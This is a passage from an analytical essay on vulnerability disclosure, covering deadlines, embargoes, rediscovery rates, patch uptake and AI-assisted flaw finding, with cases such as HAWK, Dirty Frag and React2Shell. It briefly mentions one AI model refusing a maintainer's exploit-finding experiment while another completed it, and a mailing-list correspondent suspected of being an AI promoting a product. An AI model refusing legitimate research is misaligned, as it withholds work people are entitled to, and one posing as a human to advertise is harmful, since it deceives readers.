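A change of policy at Google offers a different kind of evidence. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, describes the history in its disclosure policy FAQ, last updated in July 2025. For over a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers reported flaws privately and let the vendor decide when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws.

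Project Zero instead gives the vendor 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. If not, it publishes at the deadline, though since February 2015 it has given vendors 14 more days if they commit to releasing a fix in that time. By 29 July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under this policy. Vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch.

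The success rate since the 14-day extension came in is a little higher, at 96.9% of 1,927 flaws. Subtracting these from the total leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which the team published 35 unpatched, or 17%. After the change, vendors still missed the original 90 days about 15% of the time, but most of them finished during the extra fortnight. The improvement seems to have come mainly from giving vendors two more weeks. (Some of them may have used the two weeks only because they could.)

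Publication before a patch is rare in this record, and vendors respond mostly to the threat of it. That is good evidence for Schneier's view of deadlines and much weaker evidence for publishing everything immediately. The threat is credible only if some publications happen, and a vendor that knew of 95 of them had reason to take the next deadline seriously. Even so, Project Zero has made ten exceptions to its deadlines. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that were unusually hard to fix.

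The figures come from the team that sets the policy and recommends it to others. The team gives no percentages for the earlier decade, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway as the industry got better at patching. The team does report that one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It also believes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. Where this happens, a deadline speeds up one fix by delaying another, and the gain would shrink if everyone who found a flaw set a deadline.

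More recent figures suggest that the deadline matters much more to some vendors than to others. Project Zero now keeps a running table of its reports, as part of a trial in which it announces early that it has reported a flaw. By 3 November 2026 the table listed 57 closed reports. FreeType, a font-rendering project, had dealt with four flaws in four days or less each, and the Linux kernel developers had dealt with five in 7 to 31 days each. The threat of publication on day 90 is very unlikely to explain that speed. The chip designer Imagination took between 84 and 101 days over each of four flaws, and Samsung's chip division took 89 and 94 days over two, which looks much more like working to a deadline.

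Six further reports had passed the deadline with no fix. Five of these concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and Google had known about two of them since 17 March. The deadline Google also sets for other companies had not been enough to get those two fixed in more than seven months. The table also has a column for the date the first known user's device received the fix, but only 11 of the 57 closed reports have a date there. A quick fix by the vendor satisfies the second premise, but the third also requires the fix to reach people.

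### A scheme with no users

The clearest recent success for openness involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme that nobody had deployed. Such schemes check that a message comes from its supposed sender. HAWK's designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for schemes that would withstand quantum computers. NIST publishes the candidates so that outsiders can attack them before anyone relies on them, and HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

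On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. For a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

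A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public posting, according to a newsletter from the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). They could have repaired the scheme by doubling its key size, but its main attraction had been efficiency. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped them.

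Publication had less effect than the 17 hours suggest. Anthropic had told the designers privately in June and coordinated the public posting with them, so they had already had weeks to think about it. They also had good reason to respond well, since they had put the design forward to be tested and withdrawing it left no customer with a broken product. The case shows that openness works very well before deployment, when the remedy is to choose another design. Anthropic also asks how researchers should react in the harder case, where a model breaks a cryptographic system already in use, and leaves the answer to discussion between academics, governments and industry.

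### When maintainers can't keep up

The economic case for publication assumes that vendors have skilled staff to spare for repairing software already in use. Large companies seem to have them. In May 2026, a month after launching Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

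Much of the software that those companies depend on is open source, and small teams or volunteers maintain a lot of it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). On 22 May, it had known of patches for 97 out of 1,596, or 6%. The share with a known patch doubled, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

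These figures reflect more than how slow maintainers are, because many of the reports are recent and a project may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised the company for withholding details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger on behalf of the security firm VulnCheck and found 202 fixed findings, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 others. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had scored, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Less than a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer, since people have to check them first, so the shortage of labour begins before the vendor hears of the flaw.

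Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, has described the same shortage as someone who receives reports. Throughout 2025 curl received worthless AI-written reports, and on 1 February 2026 it stopped paying rewards for finding flaws. The worthless reports then largely disappeared, but valid ones took their place. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), he put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day.

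Most of the work in handling a vulnerability report is assessing it. Stenberg (2026) estimated in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, that assessing one issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem. A threat to publish can persuade a lazy vendor to do this work, but it doesn't help a team that is already doing as much as it can, except perhaps by changing which report the team reads first.

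Stenberg doesn't think curl can ignore the reports either, because many describe real problems and some of its maintainers sell support to customers who expect secure releases. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that maintainers of those projects rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Curl may be unusual in having got rid of its low-quality submissions.

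AI could supply some of the missing labour. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Fixing the bugs is harder to hand over to AI, because about half of AI-written patches don't work, according to a study discussed in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). For now, a maintainer still has to review them.

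Curl itself has responded by publishing more. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, Stenberg explains that the change is purely a reaction to overload. The project hopes outsiders will help assess reports, write fixes and check them before a release. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, which is why the rule excludes the worst ones. Publication is supposed to speed up repair here by recruiting helpers, a benefit missing from the usual argument that it embarrasses vendors into acting.

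The new arrangement got an early test on 5 November, when a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg spread the public filings over several days to spare the team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. When Stenberg wrote about the reports, 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme.

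## Does secrecy only hide the danger?

The risk curl takes by handling reports in public depends on how soon attackers would have found the same flaws anyway. The first premise of the transparency argument is that attackers already know about them or soon will. This premise combines three claims: secrets leak, other people rediscover them, and silence stops defenders from preparing. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, defenders may lose time to prepare even if a secret never leaks, and a secret that leaks after a month may still have given the vendor enough time to fix the flaw.

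### Bellovin's three precedents

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) after an American government agency asked researchers to withhold details of their avian flu experiments. Bellovin doubted that withholding them was the right answer and looked at the results of earlier efforts to suppress research.

In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence, concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and mentioned it in a letter to Stalin. Bellovin thinks this was arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead. The secrecy may have hidden important details, but it revealed the most important fact, that fission looked promising enough to pursue in the middle of a war.

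Flyorov could learn from the silence because physicists had been publishing on fission, and anyone who followed the journals could see them stop. A private report to a software vendor leaves no such gap, since nobody was expecting to read about the flaw. Even then, Flyorov could infer only that there was a secret. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and spies had supplied some of the details. Nobody knows how much sooner it would have done so if the physics had been in open journals, but even a modest delay can matter a lot in wartime.

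In the 1960s and 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, tried to suppress academic research on cryptography. Forcing researchers to comply raised constitutional problems, so a study group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send their papers to the NSA, which could request cuts but not require them. Bellovin says this failed to stop or even slow research. The NSA's spying may have suffered, but Bellovin argues that the agency "won by losing", because it also had to protect the country, and civilian cryptography turned out to be very good at that. For example, drug dealers in the 1990s made anonymous calls on cloned mobile phones, and cryptographic authentication has since ended that kind of attack.

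Public-key cryptography is a famous case of rediscovery. James Ellis invented it secretly at the British agency GCHQ, and Whitfield Diffie and other academics later worked it out in the open. Ellis told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did." If the NSA had got its way, that further work might never have happened. However, cryptography is used mainly for defence, so this case is weak evidence about research used mainly for attack. A scheme that researchers were free to ignore is also a poor test of whether restraint can work.

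Bellovin's remaining example is an attack on the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, that he had invented some twenty years earlier and decided not to publish. He shared the paper with CERT and with trusted colleagues, who undoubtedly passed it on. Eventually somebody used the attack. The paper might have leaked, a hacker might have stolen it, or attackers might have had the same idea. Bellovin then published the paper. He concluded that the delay had mainly held back countermeasures and that withholding the paper had been a mistake.

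I find this the most telling of the three because it concerns an attack and CERT had the details all along, yet this didn't lead to adequate countermeasures. But Bellovin can't know how many attacks the delay prevented. The paper also went to CERT without a deadline, and a deadline might have got people working on countermeasures sooner.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Ron Fouchier, one of the avian flu researchers, said in an interview quoted by Bellovin that about 1,000 experts in more than 100 organizations would need the withheld details. He added that once more than ten people have something, it is "on the street". The blog post *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company may see a vulnerability report. If each of 24 people had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about one in five. With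 1,000 such people, a leak would be practically certain. Carelessness is often enough to cause one. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies, which makes the software that starts up computers, published its own advisory eight days before the date it had agreed with other vendors.

All these stories are about secrets that came out. If somebody finds a flaw and keeps quiet, and the vendor later happens to delete the faulty code, the case usually goes unreported. To find out how often flaws stay secret, researchers need a list compiled while the flaws were still secret.

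### Rediscovery before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, is based on a list of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that came from a private group of researchers the study calls BUSBY. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly available patch. More than half of these flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended.

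Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis to estimate how long the secrets lasted. They counted an exploit as dead once an outsider disclosed the flaw or a security patch fixed it. The 127 exploits with usable records lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter died within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They also estimated that if a stockpile's owner kept throwing out the dead exploits, 5.76% of the stockpile would become public in a year and 0.87% in 90 days.

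Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from a different kind of record. They examined more than 2,600 reported flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They then counted how many of these flaws more than one finder had discovered independently. The overall share was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352), but only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a second finder.

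These figures correct a version published that July, in which the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, some of which marked repeat reports by the same person or by Google's own automatic testing system. They then checked the labelled duplicates by hand and kept only those that came from two different parties.

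The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's researchers kept flaws they could turn into working exploits, and a skilled group probably finds some that few others would. The reports to Google and Mozilla included shallow flaws that many people could find. The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart recorded when a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues recorded when a second person reported a flaw to the vendor, even if it was not yet public.

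Some of the gap also seems to come from how the figures were calculated. Ablon and Bogart's yearly figure of 5.76% is the median across many intervals, and those with few deaths pull it down. Their survival model assumes a constant risk of death. With an average life of 6.9 years, this implies about 13.5% of exploits die in a year, well inside the range that Herr and colleagues found. The implied figure for 90 days is about 3.5%, four times the one they report. The two calculations cover slightly different exploits, because the survival analysis left out those that had become unusable for other reasons or whose fate was unclear, but I would still treat 5.76% as a low estimate.

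Neither study's data could include attackers who found a flaw and told no one. Herr and colleagues could count second reports of a flaw only until it was patched, which might take just a week for an open-source project. They also noted that less serious flaws seem to have more duplicates. At the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, 16.9% of the most severe flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

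These corrections would have to be very large for the strict version of the premise to hold. In the earlier illustration, immediate publication did as well as secrecy when attackers needed about 38 days on average to find the flaw. Android had the highest rediscovery rate in either study, with 13.9% of its flaws found again within a month. At a constant rate, a flaw would take about 200 days on average to be found again.

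Flaws vary a lot around this average, though. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had been in the code for years. At least six researchers independently found one Windows flaw in 2009, according to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*. More second reports of Chrome flaws arrived in the first week than in any later period. Some flaws are therefore nearly public from the day someone finds them, but before AI most were not, and finders could not reliably tell which kind they had.

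### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

At the end of April 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a nine-year-old flaw in the kernel of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use the flaw to take full control of it. Theori found the flaw with the help of its own AI tools, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

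*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Jeff Kaufman, 2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, immediately saw that the fixes were insufficient and shared a patch the same day. Kim had found two related flaws that together gave an attacker the same control, a combination that became known as Dirty Frag. On 30 April, Kim reported it privately to the kernel's security team, under an embargo until 12 May.

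The repair followed a common Linux practice of fixing code publicly but quietly. Anyone could read the change, but only a closed list of security engineers knew why it mattered. Nine hours after Kim's report, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the two flaws.

The embargo lasted until 7 May. Brad Spengler, a security researcher who often points out such changes, had linked to the public fix without comment, which regular readers take as a sign that it repairs a vulnerability. A developer called Trevor worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and published it. Trevor told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, 2026) that they had used no AI, and that they could not have broken the embargo because they had neither known about it nor agreed to it.

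Kim consulted the maintainers of the Linux distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that most people install) and, at their request, published the full details and a working exploit that day. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches by 8 May, while several others were still preparing theirs. Microsoft reported limited activity that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

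A person reading public code ended the embargo, so AI isn't to blame for all of this. Copy Fail had also just shown every kernel researcher where to search. It inspired Kim to look for similar flaws, and Theori's scans had found more in the same area. Herr and colleagues had warned that researchers who watch each other's work aren't truly independent. So nine hours is probably typical of a flaw next to one that has just made the news, and much too short for an ordinary flaw elsewhere.

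The embargo lasted seven of its planned twelve days, during which most attackers presumably had no exploit. But most administrators also didn't know about the stopgap that Kim later published, which was to switch off the affected parts of the kernel. This broke some network services, but an administrator who didn't need them could have been safe from the first day. Kaufman argues that embargoes can increase risk by creating a false sense that there is no hurry and by limiting who can work on a fix. The claim about silence and preparation is most convincing in this case, because users could have done something before the patch.

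Kaufman recommends very short embargoes, which would get shorter as AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Fixing flaws quietly may not work for much longer either. Kaufman showed the Dirty Frag fix to three commercial AI models, and all of them immediately recognized it as a security fix. When given only the changed lines, one model rated it as certain to be a security fix, one as probable and one as unlikely. Kaufman ran each test once, without a control group, and warned readers not to make much of the comparison.

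### "Already publicly known"

Just before Dirty Frag, maintainers on the oss-security mailing list had begun to argue about embargoes. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, complained of a deluge of AI-assisted reports. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them under embargo.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the thread that Stanley had started, Bachmeyer (2026) thought maintainers should treat flaws found by an AI model as "already publicly known", because the model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question. The next person to ask may send the maintainer a duplicate report, or may exploit the flaw while the maintainer is still keeping it secret. Bachmeyer also pointed out that the work of keeping a flaw secret can delay the patch.

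Several maintainers described flaws being reported more than once. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, said that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while the embargoes were still running. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) saw duplicate reports arrive in the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) came closest to giving a rate, estimating in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, had more than one report.

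A third is well above the 21.9% that Herr and colleagues found for Android, but it is one developer's impression of one project. Its significance also depends on how quickly the duplicates come. If a third of flaws get a second report within 14 days, the longest embargo the Linux security lists allow, the average time to rediscovery is about 35 days, slightly faster than the break-even in the illustration. If it takes 90 days to reach a third, the average is about 220 days, no faster than for Android before AI. Kroah-Hartman's figure of a few days suggests that some projects are closer to the 35-day average.

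There is also much more searching for security flaws. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to a comment by its maintainer quoted in Willison (2026). That is around 240 times the earlier rate, and about three-quarters of the reports contained something worth looking at.

The main reply to Bachmeyer concerned the cost of finding a flaw. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asked whether a flaw had been found by somebody running a small model on a desktop computer or by Anthropic spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. Many more people can repeat the cheap search than will pay for the expensive one. Dahlman also expected that abandoning embargoes would slow maintainers down, because emergencies would keep interrupting their other work, and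 AI had already made flaws easier to report than to fix.

Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, disagreed about cost, arguing that a determined person could run a small model several times and have it dig deeper each time, so a bigger model only produces the same results faster. Tarreau had already largely given up on embargoes and was releasing fixes at once, but still removed unneeded details from their public descriptions. This suggests some remaining faith in obscurity, at least for the first few days.

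*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* cites a test in which the company Aisle gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. All eight models spotted the best-known flaw, which shows that a cheap model can recognize a flaw when given the right code. This supports Tarreau less than it first seems to, because Aisle had already picked out the code. In a program with millions of lines, that search may be most of the work, and Dahlman's point was about its cost.

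Dahlman's distinction seems right to me, and maintainers could use it. Whoever finds a flaw knows what the search cost and could include that in the report. If the search took one prompt and a few dollars, a long embargo protects very little. The attack on HAWK cost far more to find and stayed private for weeks. Even a high search cost isn't a safe guide for long, because searches get cheaper as models improve.

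A correspondent using a software vendor's address raised a different objection on the list, that public reports would put maintainers under more time pressure and help attackers. The correspondent had also reported about a dozen flaws to one project without hearing of any duplicates. Bachmeyer suspected that the correspondent was an AI promoting a product, and pointed out that many projects no longer answer invalid reports. Bagnall had a stronger reason for keeping some coordination. AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. This supports coordinating the release of fixes even when the flaw itself is no longer much of a secret.

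### When a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor and core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, found that attackers may not need the patch. Willison reports that in August 2026, Madhavapeddy described how OCaml developers had shared a security fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, someone was probing Madhavapeddy's website for that type of flaw. This suggests that automated systems are watching public code.

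Madhavapeddy then tried to find the flaw with AI agents, without using the fix. Knowing "roughly what it was about" was enough, according to the account quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026). Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro completed it. Madhavapeddy could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch was available.

This was one maintainer's experiment on familiar code, and it lacked the most useful comparison, a run of the same agents with no hint. If they would have found the flaw anyway, the rumour added little, and the case supports the claim that attackers soon find things for themselves. If they needed the hint, the case suggests that secrecy was protecting people until somebody talked. Aisle's test makes the second reading more plausible, since its cheap models did well once they were shown where to look.

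Project Zero is less worried about hints. The early notices in its current trial name the vendor and product but give no technical details, because the team thinks that saying a flaw exists gives attackers nothing useful. Madhavapeddy's agents had more information, because they also had a rough idea of what the problem was. Project Zero is very likely right about a product as big as Android. Attackers already assume that Android has undiscovered flaws, so a notice that someone has found one hardly narrows their search.

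I'm less sure about small projects such as FreeType. The product's name rules out nearly all the world's code, and attackers also learn from the notice that a capable team has just found something worth reporting. An attacker deciding where to spend a few thousand dollars on AI agents could use that, much as Flyorov used the missing fission papers. FreeType's developers repair their flaws within days, which leaves attackers little time to act on a notice, but a project that takes three months would be at greater risk. Project Zero could test its view by delaying the notice for a randomly chosen half of its reports and checking whether the flaws it announces without delay attract more duplicate reports or earlier attacks.

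## What published exploit code does for attackers

FreeType's developers may fix a flaw within days, but the fix protects only the computers that install it. The third premise of the transparency argument is that a fix exists and reaches the people exposed before attackers make much use of the publication. For software, researchers have measured how soon attacks follow disclosure and how soon users install patches, and most users are slower than the first attackers.

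### Earlier attacks, but not more of them

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that finders had disclosed to everyone at once with flaws that finders had first reported to the vendor or a security company. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws tended to start sooner, and they spread faster and reached more of their potential targets. But they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same for both groups.

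Both sides of the debate could cite this result. Attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working for them, so the earlier end to the attacks suggests that full disclosure also made defenders put countermeasures in place faster. In a post for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra take neither side, saying that they measured a trade-off and that the faster attacks don't prove limited disclosure is better. They add that poorer or less sophisticated people may suffer more of the harm, and that disclosure may help defenders less when they are already overburdened.

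Their data support the point about overburdened defenders. Full disclosure had a stronger effect when many new flaws were being reported, and they suspect that attackers choose busy periods on purpose. By that standard, autumn 2026 was a bad time for full disclosure. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes remarks that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), prepared for 3 November. According to Horne, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in the previous month.

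An equal number of attacks doesn't mean equal harm, because an alert records an attempt, and an attempt works only on a machine that is still vulnerable. Suppose users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 45 days, roughly the pace for the desktop programs discussed below. A thousand attempts around day 10 would hit about 860 vulnerable machines, while a thousand around day 60 would hit only about 400. Full disclosure would have to make patching six times as fast for the early attempts to succeed no more often than the late ones. The dates are hypothetical, but they show that the same number of attempts could do much more damage if they came earlier. As with the studies of vendors, nobody assigned flaws to the two groups at random.

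Patches also attract attackers. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that patched flaws drew more attacks on average than secret flaws or public, unpatched ones. After accounting for the time since publication and since the patch, the paper found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks at first, although they crept up again later. A patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then faded.

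This makes sense, since attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, but they learn little that way if they already know about it. The spike is therefore a drawback of coordinated disclosure, which reveals the flaw and releases the patch at the same time. Full disclosure avoids the spike only by revealing the flaw to attackers earlier.

More favorably for publishers, the same study found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until somebody published the flaws, and then fell quickly. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, since heavy attacks can prompt somebody to publish, which would tend to put publication near the peak.

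### Forty-five days to get halfway

The damage from the spike depends on how many computers are still unpatched. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson et al., 2015) tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Flash and Word, using antivirus data from 8.4 million computers. The median time for users to patch half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days. For 22% of updates, users had not patched half by the end of the study. Patching half took 36 days for Firefox and 247 days for Flash.

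For 54 of the flaws, databases recorded the date an exploit appeared. By that date, the median share of vulnerable computers that users had patched was at most 14%. The true share may be lower, since attackers could have had the exploit before any database recorded it. In this sample, then, exploits usually appeared before most vulnerable computers were patched. The sample is small, though, and Nappa and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers use only about 15% of known vulnerabilities.

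People who were likely to read about vulnerabilities patched soonest. It took 18 days for half of security analysts' computers to be patched, and 24 days for half of software developers'. Publication helps people like these most, but they are a tiny minority, and it exposes everyone else too. Automatic updates helped everyone, cutting the time to patch half the computers from 41 days to 27.

The data cover flaws from 2008 to 2012, and several of the programs began updating themselves only in 2012, so today's browsers are probably patched faster. According to an older study that Nappa and colleagues cite, 80% of Windows Update users received a patch within 24 hours. But even Chrome, which updated itself throughout the period, took 447 days to patch 95% of vulnerable computers, partly because the data include copies that people seldom opened. A lot of other software doesn't update itself.

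An attack can prompt people to patch. Users patched slowly after the first outbreak of the Code Red worm, but a great many patched at once when it began to spread again two weeks later. Users patched a 2002 OpenSSL flaw in two waves, one after its disclosure and another after a worm started using it. A public exploit might frighten users into patching in the same way, with less harm than a worm. Publication would then put pressure on users as it does on vendors, but only on users who had heard of the exploit.

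### What defenders want the code for

A researcher can publish a partial proof of concept, such as an input that crashes the program, as a middle option between explaining a flaw and releasing a ready tool. The crash proves the flaw is real but doesn't give anyone control of the machine.

Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at the security firm Rapid7, defends publishing exploit code in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. A security team with the exploit can run it against its own systems to check whether its defences stop the attack and its alarms go off. Security companies can give the code to an AI model and get detection rules within seconds. McKee argues that skilled attackers will write their own exploits for any flaw worth the effort, so if researchers stop publishing, only defenders will lack the code.

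McKee also concedes that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand, which "undeniably increases" the chance of attacks, and that reckless disclosure can cause real harm. The argument about skilled attackers is sound, but it doesn't cover those in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who can use an exploit but couldn't have written it.

Code can also help administrators decide which flaws to patch first. Someone with several hundred patches to install may sensibly begin with the flaws that others have shown to be exploitable. But a public "exploit" has become a less reliable sign that a flaw can be exploited. The security firm VulnCheck reviews supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the firm's acceptance rate fell from around 51% to about 45% in 2026. The most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it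 contained no exploit code. The next most common was AI-generated code that looked plausible but didn't work. Many commercial products count such entries as signs of risk without checking them.

These uses don't all need the same code. An input that crashes the old version but not the new one is often enough to check a patch. A reliable statement that a working exploit exists would be enough for setting priorities. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using without publishing any exploit code, although a flaw enters the catalogue too late to help the first victims. Only detection gives a strong reason to release something close to a real attack, because a rule that recognizes a crash may miss an exploit that takes control of the system.

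### React2Shell

React is a widely used toolkit for building websites. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson privately reported a flaw in React to its maintainers at Meta. The flaw, now known as React2Shell, let anyone on the internet take control of an affected server without logging in. The maintainers released the patches and announced the flaw together on 3 December, four days after the report, which is very fast for coordinated disclosure.

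Attackers moved faster than most server owners could. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted attacks within hours. Amazon's cloud division identified two groups linked to Chinese state interests among the attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*.

McKee writes that attackers used a public proof of concept to target more than 50 organizations within hours. But on 4 December, Rapid7 (2025), McKee's own company, knew of no working public exploit, only several unverified ones. The earliest attackers had therefore either built their own exploit from the patch and the announcement or were trying public code that may not have worked. Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* reports that Amazon's researchers were concerned about how quickly the groups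 had used public proofs of concept, so at least some were probably trying public code. McKee's 50 organizations may have been targeted slightly later, after someone had published a working exploit.

The later waves were much bigger. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) monitored 511 internet addresses that belong to no real machine, so the traffic they receive comes mainly from people scanning the internet indiscriminately. The first React2Shell exploits arrived on 5 December, from only two sources. By the end of the month, 735 sources had sent them. The peak came on 19 December, with more than 88,000 connections that day.

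Critics of published code would predict roughly this pattern, with a few capable groups on the first day and hundreds of automated scanners once exploits and scanning tools were in circulation. It doesn't prove that the code caused the growth, because the study has no comparison flaw whose code stayed private. Also, 735 addresses need not mean 735 attackers. The pattern does show how much the third premise depends on which attackers one has in mind. A server owner who patched within two weeks was safe before the peak, but nobody could rely on patching before the groups that Amazon saw began their attacks.

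### Exploitarium

The finders and maintainers of React2Shell at least gave users a patch. On 27 June 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called "bikini" began posting exploits for open-source programs on GitHub without first telling any of the maintainers. The collection, named Exploitarium, started with around 15 exploits and grew to more than 30 within days. It covered the Linux kernel, the VLC media player and the file archiver 7-Zip, among others. The researcher said they had used OpenAI's models and tools to automate the search for vulnerabilities.

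In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, Poireault (2026) asked a researcher why they had released live exploits instead of using coordinated disclosure, which they had used before. The researcher said live exploits were "the best way for people to learn" and would draw them into the field. They added that reading about a flaw that can no longer be exploited is less interesting, and that a beginner would have to install outdated software to try it out.

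The researcher defended publication as education, and did not claim that it would make anybody safer, that the maintainers were slow, or that attackers already had the exploits. Beginners would have lost little except the excitement if the researcher had published the same exploits after the patches, with a copy of the old software to practise on. Having to install an old version is a very small inconvenience compared with the exposure of everyone who uses VLC or 7-Zip.

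Some of the transparency argument's premises did hold in this case, whatever the researcher's motives. The most severe flaw was in libssh2, a library that programs use for encrypted connections, and another researcher had independently found it and reported it through formal channels. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst at Federal Signal Corporation, wrote 44 detection rules in response to the collection, much as McKee would have expected. But organizations run those rules in their monitoring systems, so the rules don't protect somebody watching films at home.

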